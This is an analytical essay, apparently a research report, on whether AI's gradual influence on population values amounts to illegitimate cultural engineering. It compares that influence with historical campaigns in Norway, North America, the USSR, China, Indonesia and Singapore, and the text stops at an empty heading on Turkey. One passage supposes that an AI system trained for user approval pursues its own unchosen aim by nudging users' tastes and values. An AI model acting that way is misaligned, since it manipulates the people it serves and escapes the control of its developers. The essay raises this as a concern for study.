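# When gradual AI influence on a population's values becomes illegitimate cultural engineering

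## What counts as changing a population's values

Governments, churches and empires have often set out to change a whole population's language, beliefs or values. Some met resistance for generations, while in other cases the great-grandchildren of the people they changed regard the result as simply who they are. One example is a school that punishes children for speaking their home language. It does this openly, so the children know what the school forbids and their parents know who gave the order.

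A writing assistant that makes millions of people's sentences a little more alike seems very different from the school. Nobody is punished, and each user takes a suggestion because it reads well. The company behind the assistant may never have wanted anyone's sentences to converge. Still, both the school and the assistant can change a population. Most people would condemn the school at once. The assistant is harder to judge because it lacks the penalty and the order that make the school objectionable, but those may not be the only things that can make such an influence wrong.

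### Values, attitudes and how they change

A *value* is a lasting view of what is good, right or worth doing, while an *attitude* is a measured opinion on one issue. Someone persuaded by a good argument to support a higher fuel tax has changed an attitude, but someone who comes to think that grown children owe their parents less obedience has changed a value, and a dozen attitudes may follow from it. Most persuasion experiments measure opinion on a single issue soon after a single exposure, so they record changes in attitudes. Concluding that values have changed requires a further inference, and usually years of further data.

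Values are only one part of culture. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that the word "culture" first referred to the way of life of particular peoples, and now covers so much, including values, practices, norms, symbols and tools, that some scholars call it impossible to measure. It helps to name the part that changed, since people can take up a new official language and keep their religion.

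A population's values can shift because individuals change their minds. They can also shift as older people die and are replaced by younger people who grew up with different values, which is one reason states that want lasting change take an interest in schools. The variety of values can also shrink while the average stays the same. If half a country prizes tradition, the other half prizes novelty, and everyone moves towards the middle, a survey that reports only the average will show no change, even though people's values have become much more alike.

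*Cultural engineering* is deliberate, sustained effort by a powerful body to change a population's language, religion, identity or values. *Steering* is influence aimed at a chosen result, whether by a developer, a state or an AI system itself. It may be brief or small. *Drift* is gradual change in a population's values that nobody chose. These terms describe where a change came from, not how large it was. Drift can change a country more than decades of government steering.

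An influence is *accepted* if most of the people it affects either do not resist it or endorse it afterwards. This is a low bar, because people who agree, do not care, are afraid or never noticed all count as not resisting. An influence is *legitimate* if its makers or defenders could justify it to the people influenced, by standards that the influence did not itself produce. Without that last condition, a sufficiently thorough campaign could become legitimate by teaching a generation that it was good for them.

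### The history of the phrase

The term "cultural engineering" has been used as the name of a utopian programme, a neutral scholarly label, a description of an official duty and an accusation. In 1948 the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by the rewards and penalties in a person's surroundings, published *Walden Two*, a novel about a happy commune where volunteer caretakers raise the children together. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series, describes cultural engineering as central to the commune's success. Skinner made the case again in 1971 in a nonfiction book, *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*. Time magazine summarised its message as a claim that humanity can no longer allow itself freedom and must replace it with control over people's conduct and culture, and reported that Skinner's popularity had caused alarm and anger.

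Skinner argued that all control comes from the environment, so anyone who seems to hand control back to the individual has only moved from "one mode of control to another". In a December 1971 review (chomsky.info, 1971), the linguist Noam Chomsky asked what Skinner's science had demonstrated about controlling behaviour. That is a fair challenge to the claim that the technology works. It is a weaker objection to the claim that control always comes from the environment, because nobody forms values without outside influence, and a child whom the school leaves alone will learn from parents, neighbours and advertisers instead. Legitimacy therefore cannot mean the absence of influence. But that does not make all modes of control equivalent, because people can see some of them, argue with them and walk away from them, but cannot do so with others.

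A year after Skinner's book, the Kenyan political scientist Ali Mazrui, then teaching in Uganda, used the phrase in the title of *Cultural engineering and nation-building in East Africa* (1972). In writing on national integration, the phrase was not pejorative. Colonial powers had drawn borders around peoples with different languages and customs and had made little effort to turn them into nations, so the governments that inherited those borders had to try. Uchendu (1977), in *The Challenge of Cultural Transition in Sub-Saharan Africa*, defined cultural engineering as "the deliberate political effort to channel behavior toward maximizing national objectives", above all national integration. Uchendu also argued that new states had to find national symbols that did not alienate their own traditions, that some strain was unavoidable, and that a cultural policy would work only if ordinary people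 lived by it, because they build the culture.

A neutral label such as "nation-building" can cover measures that are not neutral. Rugumamu's *Nation-building Project in Tanzania* recounts that Tanzania, often cited as the region's success, also passed politically restrictive laws during its nation-building years. One of them abolished the post of traditional chief in 1962, while the government strengthened elected village councils.

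By the late 1990s, "cultural engineering" had become a term of criticism in African development work. Kerr, in *Cultural Engineering and Development*, wrote of its "excesses" and of a "developmental imperialism" in which outside agencies reshape village culture to carry their messages. In Iran, cultural engineering became government policy. The Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which sets the Islamic Republic's cultural policy, lists it among the tasks it received after the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, renewed the council's membership in May 2007. In 2013 the council's secretariat published a "cultural engineering map of the country", whose targets include Iranian citizens, Persian speakers elsewhere and "the international community". Fair Observer's *Iran's Quest for a New Islamic Civilization* (2017), an opinion article, quotes Khamenei defining the task as "redesigning, reforming,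 purification and transcending" the country's cultural, social, political and economic systems.

Golkar (2012), in *Cultural Engineering Under Authoritarian Regimes*, uses "cultural engineering" as a criticism of what the Iranian state did to universities. In three waves beginning in 1980, the state expelled professors, screened students for loyalty and rewrote textbooks. Golkar judges the effort a failure, and cites a BBC figure that 70% of professors and students voted against the sitting president in 2009, after four years of the third wave. A vote against one president is a poor measure of religious belief, but it suggests that the campaign had not produced the loyal graduates it was meant to produce.

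The neutral sense is the most useful of these because if the definition included wrongness, we couldn't ask which campaigns were wrong.

### Did it work, did people accept it, was it legitimate?

People who argue about cultural campaigns often treat these questions as one. Defenders point to results, or to the lack of protest, as if either showed that a campaign was legitimate. Critics sometimes assume that an illegitimate campaign must have failed.

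A health campaign in rural Malawi shows how the answers can differ. In the late 1980s Kerr, a theatre scholar, helped run the project in the Liwonde district with funding from the German aid agency GTZ. The organisers had learned from earlier work in Zambia, where university teams brought villages ready-made plays with a radical message. In Liwonde, villagers set up their own health committees and used their own songs and sketches to discuss how to prevent water-borne disease. According to Kerr, the campaign made identifiable improvements to people's lives, and the performances contributed to them.

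The campaign worked, at least as a health campaign. Kerr had also hoped that the committees would grow into a radical opposition to local elites, and by that measure it failed. Whether an influence "worked" therefore depends on whose aim it is judged by. People joined in, and they sometimes used the plays for their own purposes. In one village play, performers revealed that an area committee was reselling donated medicines. The whole committee resigned, and the community elected another. But such things happened only when outsiders were there as witnesses. The ruling party had representatives and spies in every village, so quiet participation is weak evidence of what people thought.

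Kerr raises a different kind of doubt, about legitimacy. Agencies under contract to deliver results had wedding and initiation songs reworded to tell people to dig latrines or use condoms. In Kerr's view, a song stays part of a community's culture only if changes to it come from within the community. Someone else might reply that clean water is worth a rewritten song. Neither disease data nor a count of how many villagers sang along will settle that disagreement. The first two questions can be addressed by measurement, but this third one requires an argument about what people owe one another, to which measurements are only an input.

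### AI models as cultural technologies

More than a billion people now use AI systems, and a handful of models produce most of the answers they get. Parents and opposition parties can read a school textbook and object to what it says, but nobody outside a company can read the many millions of private conversations in which its chatbot advises people on marriage, work or faith. When those conversations push people in some direction, the push may be unintended.

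Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy because they all handle information in a similar way. A market price compresses what countless buyers and sellers know into one number, which a producer can act on without understanding the rest. A bureaucracy sorts people into categories so that officials can manage them. Such summaries discard a great deal, and they also shape the knowledge and decisions of the people they summarise. On this account, a large model summarises the text and images that people have put online and lets others rework them. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing indirectly on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers whose ratings of sample answers developers used in training.

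This account also explains how culture could change without anyone intending it. Models reproduce what is common in their training data more accurately than what is rare. Farrell and colleagues think this could flatten culture, much as the sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracy would. They also take seriously the possibility that AI could make culture more varied, and suggest that developers could build collections of models with different perspectives that debate one another. Both possibilities are inferred from how the technology works, and which one will occur remains an open question.

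If the comparison with print and markets holds, there is a precedent both for large-scale value change without a campaign behind it and for the response. Print eventually got editors and libel law, and markets got deposit insurance and securities regulators, because people worked for them over a long time. But AI differs from the price system in ways that weaken the comparison. People confide in AI models, which they don't do with prices. Nobody owns the price system, while a few companies own the leading models, a concern the paper also raises. One company can retrain a model and change the answers that all of its users receive.

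The 2025 paper insisted that large models are not agents and that AI systems remained very far from the human capacity to form new goals. That part has dated, since companies now deploy models as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Guilbeault and colleagues, who include one of the earlier paper's authors, still describe AI as a cultural technology but add that a model is also "a new actor" in the culture. They call it both a mirror and an engine, because researchers use models to study what a culture associates with what, while the same models write text that people go on to read and repeat. They argue that the better a model reflects a culture, the worse it forecasts that culture, because the model has become part of what it measures. This makes drift hard to detect, because once people write with a model's help, a sample of their writing is partly a sample of the model's, and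 no unaffected population remains for comparison.

### Four sources of influence

An AI system's influence on values can come from nobody, from a developer, from a state, or from the model itself.

Change in a population's values that nobody directs is drift. Mazrui made a similar distinction in *The Different Concepts of Revolution in East Africa*, where Tanzania under its socialist president Julius Nyerere represents change that leaders instigate and guide, and Kenya represents "the sheer momentum of unguided social change". Mazrui judged Kenya's transformation more fundamental in some respects, so undirected change can have large effects. It may also be harmful. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Skinner's One Ring To Rule Culture*, treats cultural drift as a more serious problem than any that Skinner used to justify designing cultures.

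A developer steers when it trains a model towards a result it has chosen, by selecting training text, instructing raters or writing rules of conduct. Some of this is unavoidable, since a company that lets its model discuss moral questions has to train it to discuss them in some way. A state can steer by passing laws, putting pressure on companies or running its own model. State steering comes closest to the old campaigns, except that users may never see the order. Well before chatbots were common, Iran's council extended its 2013 map to state-controlled cyberspace, as Fair Observer notes.

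The strangest source is the model itself. Training might leave a system with an aim that neither its developer nor any government chose, and the system might then influence people in ways that serve that aim. Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for users' approval, and the chatbot comes to encourage tastes that are easy to satisfy. The developer would not have asked for this, but it would not be drift, because the influence has a target.

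Real cases will often be mixed. Mazrui's example is a pair of trade licensing laws that Kenya and Uganda passed in 1969 to help African businessmen take over from Asian ones. The purpose was economic, but Mazrui expected that people who had to learn commerce would also learn its philosophy, and that this might change their psychology more than any nationalisation could. A developer that trains a model to be agreeable because agreeable products sell is in a similar position. Mazrui also separated instigating a change from guiding it once it has begun, and this distinction may be more useful for AI. If a company discovers that its model is shifting users' values in a direction it never chose, and leaves the model alone because the shift is good for business, the company has then chosen the result, even though the model hasn't changed.

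## State campaigns that relied on coercion

A state campaign usually leaves more evidence than drift, because somebody has to pay for it, write its rules and check its results. Norway's campaign against the languages of its northern minorities is unusually well documented, with much of the evidence in routine administrative records of pay scales, land sales and staff appointments.

### Norwegianisation of the Sámi and Kven

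The Sámi are the Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia's Kola peninsula, and the Kven are descendants of Finnish settlers in northern Norway. After Norway gained its own constitution in 1814, the first senior officials who dealt with the Sámi treated their language as equal to Norwegian. A clergyman, N. V. Stockfleth, translated books into Sámi for schools and churches. The Norwegian upper class of Finnmark, the northernmost county, objected. *Assimilation of the Sami* (Minde, 2005) dates the campaign to assimilate the Sámi and Kven from 1851, when the Storting, Norway's parliament, created the Lapp Fund, a budget item to promote the teaching of Norwegian in districts with mixed populations.

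The stated aim was to enlighten the Sámi and bring them into the nation. From the late 1860s politicians added security as a second aim, because Finnish immigration was growing and they feared for the border. The fund was never large. It received about 0.02% of public administration spending in 1865 and about 0.1% in 1910.

An instruction of 1880 tightened the rules further. It required all Sámi and Kven children to learn to speak, read and write Norwegian, and it dropped the clauses about teaching them their own language. Teachers who could not show good results were denied a pay rise, which was worth between 23% and 30% of the wage for someone with seven years' service. Sámi and Kven teachers saw no point in applying for it, while Norwegian teachers came to depend on it and so had a financial reason to document their zeal for the policy. The pay rise let the state enforce the policy without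 putting an inspector in every classroom.

From 1898, teachers in Norway could use Sámi or Kven only to explain what children could not otherwise understand, and had to check that pupils did not speak those languages even during breaks. In 1877 a ministry official had proposed barring teachers of Sámi or Kven descent, arguing that they did little to Norwegianise their own people. Nothing came of the proposal at first, but by the early twentieth century the authorities were choosing ethnic Norwegians for posts in minority areas. *The land sales act of 1902 as a means of norwegianization* (Jernsletten, 1986) describes land sales law as a tool of nationality policy in the north. Under the act's rules, only people who could speak, read and write Norwegian and used it daily could buy state land in Finnmark.

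In 1902 the state transferred control of the schools from local clergy to a county director, Bernt Thomassen. The following year he took over a lesson in the village of Lakselv to demonstrate how to teach Norwegian without using the children's language. According to a Sámi newspaper, he shouted "Go out!" at a child who did not understand, threw the child into the hall, did the same to another, and banged a stick on the table until the whole class was terrified. Thomassen replied in the same paper, where he largely confirmed the events but described a simple and effective lesson in the word "out", with a little banging to get the children's attention.

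Thomassen was probably sincere when, as director, he told the ministry in 1907 that Norwegianisation "paves the way for development and progress even for these people". Kortekangas, a historian of Sámi education, likewise finds that the school policy as a whole was meant both to give minorities an equal, Norwegian-speaking citizenship and to eradicate their languages. Other officials did not intend to help the Sámi. Christian Brygfjeld, who held Thomassen's post from 1923, called the remaining Sámi "degenerated" and justified the policy by Norwegian racial superiority.

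The state built boarding schools across Finnmark to separate pupils from their home surroundings. As Sámi people began to organise nationally, officials became less open. In 1921 they renamed the Lapp Fund "Special grants for elementary schools in Finmark's rural districts" and went on spending the money as before. In 1931 they brought the measures together under a secret Finnmark Board. Minde attributes the secrecy partly to organised Sámi criticism of the schools. By then officials could hardly claim to be justifying the policy to the people it affected, since they were hiding it from them.

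According to Nordlige folk, a website on the history of northern peoples that draws on the truth commission's report, Norway's parliament, the Storting, supported Norwegianisation almost unanimously from the end of the nineteenth century until the Second World War. The Sámi teacher Isak Saba sat in parliament from 1906 to 1912, but the minority had far too little influence to stop the policy. A vote can show that a majority accepts a campaign, but it is very weak evidence that the majority has justified it to the minority.

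The change is easiest to see in Kvænangen, a coastal municipality where the census recorded 44% of the population as Sámi in 1930 and none in 1950. The German occupation and a forced evacuation fell between those dates, but largely the same families lived there before and after. The census is a poor guide to what people spoke at home, and not everyone there can have forgotten being Sámi, but nobody counted as Sámi in public any more. Minde cites the anthropologist Harald Eidheim, who found that Norwegians and Sámi alike treated Sámi things as beggarly and old-fashioned, so people hid them from outsiders. By then, shame was driving much of the assimilation without the state having to spend anything.

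There was remarkably little unrest. Minde and the historians the account relies on attribute this to powerlessness rather than consent, which seems right given how dependent these communities were on the state. The 1898 decree formally lasted until parliament debated a new Sámi policy in 1963, and some schools went on enforcing it afterwards. One teacher from Oslo recalled the headmaster ordering that children never speak Sámi or Finnish, even after school hours.

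### The Nordic truth commissions

A truth commission is an official body that investigates past abuses, usually by combining archives with testimony. Norway's parliament, the Storting, appointed a 12-member commission in 2018, chaired by former minister Dagfinn Høybråten. Its mandate, set out in the Storting's *The Truth and Reconciliation Commission*, was to map the policy, investigate its effects up to the present, and propose measures for reconciliation. In 2019 parliament added the Forest Finns, another minority, to the mandate. The commission collected 766 personal stories and reported on 1 June 2023. It found that the state had "committed an injustice" against all these groups (quoted in International Law Observer's *Setting a Standard for Reconciliation in Scandinavia?*) and that the damage to their languages and ways of life continues.

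On 12 November 2024 the Storting apologised for the part that earlier parliaments had played. *The beginning of Norway's reconciliation process* (Nonbo Andersen, Dankertsen and Habbestad, 2024) explains that the apology was one of 17 decisions. Nine of them concern the Sámi and Kven languages. The Progress Party voted against all 17, saying it saw no need to apologise for something that happened so long ago. Members on the left complained that parliament had omitted the commission's recommendations on land, fishing and reindeer herding. The president of Norway's Sámi Parliament, an elected assembly, wrote in Arctic Circle's *Reclaiming Truth* that apologies alone do not repair trust.

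Finland's commission reported on 4 December 2025 after hearing almost 400 Sámi. Radio Canada International's *Finland’s Truth and Reconciliation Commission makes 70 recommendations* reports that Finland had no explicit assimilation law, but schools and dormitories treated Finnish as the norm and the Sámi languages slowly eroded. This is the closest Nordic case to influence through a default, where an institution works in one language and leaves people to adjust. The schools were still harsh, though. An AFP report, *Truth commission urges Finland to rectify Sami injustices*, describes boarding schools and bans on speaking Sámi. The prime minister, Petteri Orpo, accepted that the state must apologise. *Finland's promise to the Sámi* notes that the government then set up a parliamentary group to follow up the findings but appointed no Sámi to it.

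Sweden's truth commission followed on 30 September 2026 with a report of more than 1,000 pages on how state and church treated the Sámi over 400 years. According to Demokraatti's *Ruotsin totuuskomissio* (2026), it made over 70 proposals and asked the state to apologise as soon as possible to Sámi whom it took from their families as children. *Sanningskommissionen* (Säfvelin, 2026) lists wrongs for which the commission holds the state responsible, including land loss, forced relocation, language shift and the nomad schools. The nomad schools show that a state can coerce people by trying to keep their culture unchanged as well as by replacing it. Sweden created them in the 1910s to keep the children of reindeer herders apart from Swedish society, in the belief that herders should stay herders, while it expected other Sámi to become Swedes.

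Sweden has not settled whether it will apologise to the Sami. Days after the report came out, the broadcaster SVT asked every party in parliament about an apology. Hermansson (2026), in *SD vill inte att staten ber om ursäkt till samerna*, reports that the Sweden Democrats said no, the Left and the Greens said yes, and the rest had no clear position or would not comment.

### Boarding schools in North America

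Canada and the United States relied much more heavily on removing children from home, and their officials said openly that removal was the purpose. Canada's first prime minister, John A. Macdonald, told parliament in 1883 that a child who went to school on a reserve would remain "a savage" who could read and write, and that the government should therefore take children away from their parents' influence. Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the Carlisle Indian Industrial School in Pennsylvania in 1879, summed up the American aim in an 1892 speech: "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man."

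In Canada, churches already ran some boarding schools for Indigenous children when the federal government began to fund a national system in the 1880s. In 1920 the government gave itself the power to compel attendance. Teachers cut children's hair, replaced their clothes and often their names, and punished them for speaking their own languages. The government also banned the potlatch, a ceremony central to the peoples of the Pacific coast, from 1885. Under the Indian Act of 1876, an Indian who took a university degree or became a lawyer or clergyman lost legal status as an Indian, so success at school could end a person's membership of the community.

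More than 150,000 Indigenous children attended Canada's residential schools before the last of them closed in the 1990s. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which grew out of the settlement of a class action by former pupils, heard from more than 6,500 witnesses and reported in 2015. It identified about 3,200 deaths in the school records, almost a third of them recorded without the child's name. The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation has since raised the count above 4,000. Tuberculosis was the leading cause of death in the early decades, and a government doctor, Peter Bryce, had warned about it in 1907. The prime minister apologised for the schools in 2008. The commission later concluded that the system was "cultural genocide", though the term's legal standing is a separate question.

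The United States began earlier, with a fund that Congress created in 1819 to pay for "civilizing" Indigenous people. Congress authorised compulsory school attendance in 1891, and in 1893 it let officials withhold food rations from families who kept their children at home. On reservations where people could no longer hunt, families had little choice but to comply. The Department of the Interior, which had run the system, published its investigation in 2022 and 2024. It counted 417 federally supported schools between 1819 and 1969, identified more than 18,000 pupils by name and found at least 973 deaths, but said the true numbers of pupils and deaths were higher. President Biden apologised in October 2024. That December, The Washington Post put the deaths at 3,104 after searching further records.

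Deaths measure the harm the schools did but not their cultural effect, which is harder to isolate. In Canada's 2021 census, about 13% of Indigenous people said they could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language. The schools surely contributed to this low share, since pupils punished for speaking a language often did not teach it to their children. The reserve system, migration to cities and English-language television also contributed. The schools also had an effect that Pratt did not intend. They put children from many nations together and taught them all English, and some former pupils helped found the Society of American Indians in 1911, an early national movement for Indigenous rights. This is a form of backlash, though the identity that emerged was partly new.

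### The Soviet campaign against religion

The Bolsheviks wanted to end religious belief, which their 1919 party programme treated as a prejudice that education and propaganda would remove. A decree of January 1918 had already taken away the churches' right to own property and ended religious teaching in schools. In 1922 the state seized church valuables, officially to relieve a famine, and put clergy who resisted on trial. The League of the Godless, founded in 1925, gave lectures and printed magazines, and by the early 1930s it claimed more than five million members.

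The Soviet state also imposed many lesser penalties. Priests could not vote until 1936. They paid higher taxes and often got no ration cards, and their children had trouble entering university. A 1929 law confined congregations to worship and forbade them to run charities or children's groups. During the terror of 1937 and 1938, the police shot tens of thousands of clergy and active believers. By 1939 only a few hundred of the tens of thousands of Russian Orthodox parish churches were still open.

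The Soviet census of January 1937 asked about religion, and about 57% of those over 15 who answered called themselves believers. Telling an official this was risky that year, so the true figure was probably higher. The government suppressed the census, chiefly because it showed too small a population. Twenty years of pressure had destroyed religious institutions much faster than religious beliefs. Stalin let the Orthodox Church rebuild during the war, and Khrushchev then closed roughly half of its parishes between 1958 and 1964. Pressure continued at a lower level until the late 1980s.

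In Muslim Central Asia, the Communist Party hoped to win over women. On 8 March 1927 it launched the *hujum*, or "assault", in Uzbekistan, where women in the towns wore a heavy robe and a horsehair veil. Activists held public meetings at which women threw their veils onto bonfires, and the party told its male members to bring their wives. Many of the women put the veil back on within days. Men killed around 2,000 women in the next few years, often for having unveiled. Douglas Northrop's *Veiled Empire* (2004) argues that the campaign turned the veil into an emblem of resistance to Moscow. Marianne Kamp's *The New Woman in Uzbekistan* (2006) gives more weight to Uzbek women who had wanted change before the party arrived, and for whom the state was an unreliable ally. If Kamp is right, the *hujum* made a reform with some local support look foreign, which put its supporters in danger. The veil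 did disappear from most public life over the following decades, as schooling and paid work spread. The same state was behind both the coercion and this slower change, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The end of communist rule came close to testing whether enforced disbelief lasts, and the results were opposite in two places. *Russians Return to Religion, But Not to Church* (Pew Research Center, 2014) found that the share of Russian adults who called themselves Orthodox rose from 31% in 1991 to 72% in 2008, but the share who attended a service at least once a month rose only from 2% to 7%. The state also reversed its judgment of the campaign, and in 1996 President Yeltsin ordered the rehabilitation of clergy and believers whom it had persecuted.

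Eastern Germany saw no such recovery, although its communist government had used much less violence than the Soviet one. From 1954 it promoted the *Jugendweihe*, a secular coming-of-age ceremony that competed with Protestant confirmation. Young people who refused it risked being denied a place at an advanced school or university, and within a few years most teenagers took part. Membership of the Protestant churches fell from about four-fifths of the population around 1950 to about a quarter in 1989. Tom Smith's *Beliefs about God across Time and Countries* (2012) reports that, nearly two decades after reunification, 52% of eastern Germans told the International Social Survey Programme that they did not believe in God, the highest share of any population in the survey.

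East Germany and Russia differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that gentle administrative pressure works where terror fails. Eastern Germans were already less regular churchgoers than western Germans before 1945, and Protestantism had no special link to being East German, while in Russia Orthodoxy offered a national identity just as the Soviet one collapsed. Still, coerced change doesn't always reverse once the coercion stops. Most eastern Germans have stayed away from church even though they are free to return, and many regard unbelief as their own view.

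### China's policies in Tibet and Xinjiang

China's present campaign aims to build what its leader, Xi Jinping, calls a strong sense of community for the Chinese nation. The constitution lets every ethnic group use and develop its own language, and for decades many minority schools taught in that language, with Mandarin as a subject. Since the 2000s the government has gradually made Mandarin the language of teaching and the minority language a subject. In 2021 it told preschools in minority areas to use Mandarin. That year the national legislature's legal office also declared that local rules guaranteeing teaching in minority languages were unconstitutional.

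In Tibetan areas, officials closed many village schools and sent the pupils to boarding schools further away. In February 2023 three UN human rights experts said that this system affected about a million Tibetan children and amounted in practice to compulsory teaching in Mandarin. The Chinese government says that the population is too scattered for village schools, boarding is voluntary, pupils go home at weekends and holidays, and Mandarin helps them find work. Some of this is true, and boarding is common in rural China, though far less so than in Tibetan areas. But it is hard to call boarding voluntary when no other school is within reach. People who contest the policy have little protection. Tashi Wangchuk, a shopkeeper who asked in a New York Times video for more Tibetan in schools, received a five-year prison sentence in 2018 for inciting separatism.

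Coercion has been far harsher in Xinjiang, home of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. After several deadly attacks by Uyghur militants, the region's government adopted rules in 2017 that banned full-face veils and "abnormal" beards and treated refusing state television as a sign of extremism. It also detained people, by common estimates up to a million or more, in what it called vocational training centres. Beijing describes the centres as a lawful programme against terrorism, says that everyone had graduated by the end of 2019, and points out that the attacks have stopped. Critics cite satellite images, leaked police files, interviews with former detainees and the government's own statistics, which show the region's birth rate falling by about half between 2017 and 2019. After reviewing much of this evidence, the UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detentions "may constitute"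 crimes against humanity. That October, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 not to debate the findings.

Detention has overshadowed the milder measures, some of which look much like Norway's. In 2014 a county in southern Xinjiang began paying couples 10,000 yuan a year for up to five years if one partner was Han Chinese and the other came from a minority. Governments at every level give prizes to model families and schools for "ethnic unity". Rights groups report that applicants for government jobs in Tibet have to oppose the Dalai Lama. People are formally free to decline each of these.

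In March 2026 the National People's Congress made the policy national law by passing the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, which took effect on 1 July. It requires Mandarin teaching from preschool, requires parents to bring their children up to love the Communist Party, and provides for action against people outside China who undermine ethnic unity. Supporters say the law defends equality and shared prosperity. Critics reply that it leaves minorities no lawful way to object to the state's version of unity. It is too early to know how the campaign will affect people's values. Foreign researchers cannot work freely in either region, and survey answers there would be less reliable than those in the Soviet census of 1937.

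### How far the cases can be trusted

The known coercive campaigns are those that did enough harm for somebody to investigate. Commissions of inquiry rarely examine failed campaigns that had little effect on people. They also rarely examine the most complete successes, because a minority that has wholly disappeared leaves no descendants to ask for an inquiry. The Coast Sámi came close to disappearing in areas such as Kvænangen. We therefore cannot estimate from the known cases how often coercion works or how often it causes lasting damage.

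Truth commissions are good at establishing what officials did, since budgets and decrees survive and witnesses can confirm how teachers applied them. They are less able to show how typical each experience was, because people choose whether to testify, and those with the worst memories may be the keenest to speak or the least able to. Minde describes an interview with an elderly couple in which the wife began to tell how a teacher had mocked the children for knowing only Sámi, and the husband interrupted to say that enough had been said. Norway's commission also held mostly closed meetings, and according to International Law Observer, only 37% of survey respondents had heard of it in May 2022. In an article summarised in Sámi logut muitalit's *Summary and recommendations*, the scholar Torkel Brekke argues that Norwegian policy on the Sámi suffers from a lack of basic knowledge and from disagreement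 about what counts as knowledge.

Even perfect testimony would not show what would have happened without the campaign. Small languages lost speakers across Europe and North America in the same period, including in places where no school punished anyone for using them. Roads, wage labour and radio all favoured the language of the state. Researchers need a comparison group of similar people who were not subject to a policy to separate its effect from these other influences, as they have for French schooling and for American bans on teaching in German. Such a group is harder to find in Norway because the state built roads as part of its campaign. From 1869 to 1876 parliament spent about as much each year on roads in one border district as on the entire Lapp Fund, and gave the work priority because it expected roads to make people more Norwegian.

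## Campaigns that were largely accepted, and the features that set them apart

Some governments have changed how a whole country speaks or writes without leaving a large group of people who want an apology. Indonesia, Singapore and Turkey did so in the twentieth century, using schools and official pressure as Norway had. But Indonesia and Turkey treated some minorities much more harshly than the majority, and in Singapore some of the harm became clear only decades later.

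### Indonesia's choice of a minority language

In the 1920s, nationalists in the Dutch East Indies chose Malay as the national language, though perhaps one person in twenty spoke it at home. Javanese was the obvious candidate, as the first language of more than two-fifths of the population. But many people across the islands already knew some Malay, because traders had used simple forms of it in ports for centuries and the Dutch used it to deal with local officials. In October 1928, a congress of youth organisations from Java, Sumatra, Ambon and elsewhere pledged loyalty to one homeland and one nation. They also promised to uphold Malay, which they renamed Indonesian, as the language of unity, without requiring anyone to stop speaking other languages.

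The choice meant that the Javanese, the largest group, had to learn a second language like almost everyone else. The other islands probably went along with it mainly because the Javanese were not imposing their own language on them. Tanzania later made a similar choice with Swahili.

The early spread of Indonesian was partly involuntary. Japan occupied the islands in 1942, banned Dutch, and ran schools and offices largely in Indonesian because hardly anyone there knew Japanese. The 1945 constitution then made Indonesian the language of the state, and its official commentary committed the state to respecting and preserving regional languages. A 1950 education law let schools teach in those languages for the first three years. In the 1980 census, about 61% of people could speak Indonesian, but only 12% used it as their main language at home. By 2010, more than 90% could speak it and about 20%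 used it at home. Several regions rebelled against Jakarta in the 1950s, but their main grievances were about power, money and religion, and none of the large revolts made rejecting Indonesian a central demand.

The balance may not last, because a policy that only adds a language can still lead to the loss of others generations later. City parents increasingly raise their children in Indonesian, especially when the parents come from different regions, and many of the country's roughly 700 languages are losing young speakers though no one banned them.

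Indonesia did use bans against some people. From the late 1960s President Suharto's government closed Chinese-language schools, kept Chinese script out of public view and pressed Chinese Indonesians to take Indonesian-sounding names. Most of these rules lasted until after Suharto's fall in 1998. Most of Indonesia had accepted the Indonesian language, but in East Timor it was the language of an occupying army. Indonesia invaded in 1975 and replaced Portuguese with Indonesian in schools. When East Timor became independent in 2002, it made Tetum and Portuguese its official languages and gave Indonesian only working-language status.

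### Singapore's Speak Mandarin campaign

About three-quarters of Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese, and in 1979 most of them spoke Hokkien, Teochew, Cantonese or another southern Chinese language at home. The government calls these languages dialects, although Hokkien and Cantonese speakers cannot understand each other. Very few families spoke Mandarin at home. Culturepaedia's *Mandarin in Singapore* notes that 0.1% of the Chinese population claimed it as a mother tongue in the 1957 census, though 26.7% said they could speak it.

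In Singapore, schools taught every pupil English and a "mother tongue", which the state assigned by ethnic group. A child from a Hokkien-speaking home therefore had to master two languages that nobody in the family used, and a government report in early 1979 found that many pupils were failing to do so. To solve this, Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew set out to change what people spoke at home. That September he launched the Speak Mandarin campaign, which asked Chinese Singaporeans to use more Mandarin and less dialect. The state put up posters, ran courses and told officials to serve the public in Mandarin. Over the next few years broadcasters dropped programmes in the other Chinese languages, and popular Hong Kong dramas were dubbed into Mandarin, but no law stopped anyone from speaking Hokkien to their children.

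The shift was fast. In 1980, according to the expatriate guide Expatica, around 60% of the population spoke a Chinese language other than Mandarin at home and about 10% spoke Mandarin. The share speaking those other Chinese languages was down to 14.3% in 2010, 8.7% in 2020 and 4.9% in 2025, according to the Singapore Department of Statistics.

The campaign moved people away from Hokkien and Cantonese but had less lasting success in making Mandarin the language of the home. The share of Chinese Singaporeans who mostly spoke Mandarin at home peaked at close to half around 2010 and had fallen to 36% by 2025, because families were switching to English. The Singapore Department of Statistics' *Report on the General Household Survey 2025* found that 58.1% of all residents now speak mainly English at home, although four-fifths of those also use another language there.

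There was little organised resistance, though Singapore has had the same governing party since 1959 and critics of official policy have had limited room to organise. Later regrets were mostly about families. Grandparents who knew only Hokkien or Teochew lost their television programmes and, in many homes, a common language with their grandchildren. In 2009 Lee admitted that schools had taught Mandarin the wrong way and put English-speaking children off it, but that same year his private secretary publicly called it stupid to promote the dialects. In 2016, however, the state returned Hokkien to free-to-air television with a drama series that explained government schemes to older viewers, because some of them still couldn't follow any other language.

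People's attachments to languages may be changing too. The Star's *Use Singlish at work?* (2026) describes a survey in which the share of respondents who identified most with their mother tongue or their parents' dialects fell from 65.1% in 2013 to 50.4% in 2024. The survey can't show how much of the decline is due to the campaign and how much to English.

### Turkey's new alphabet and vocabulary

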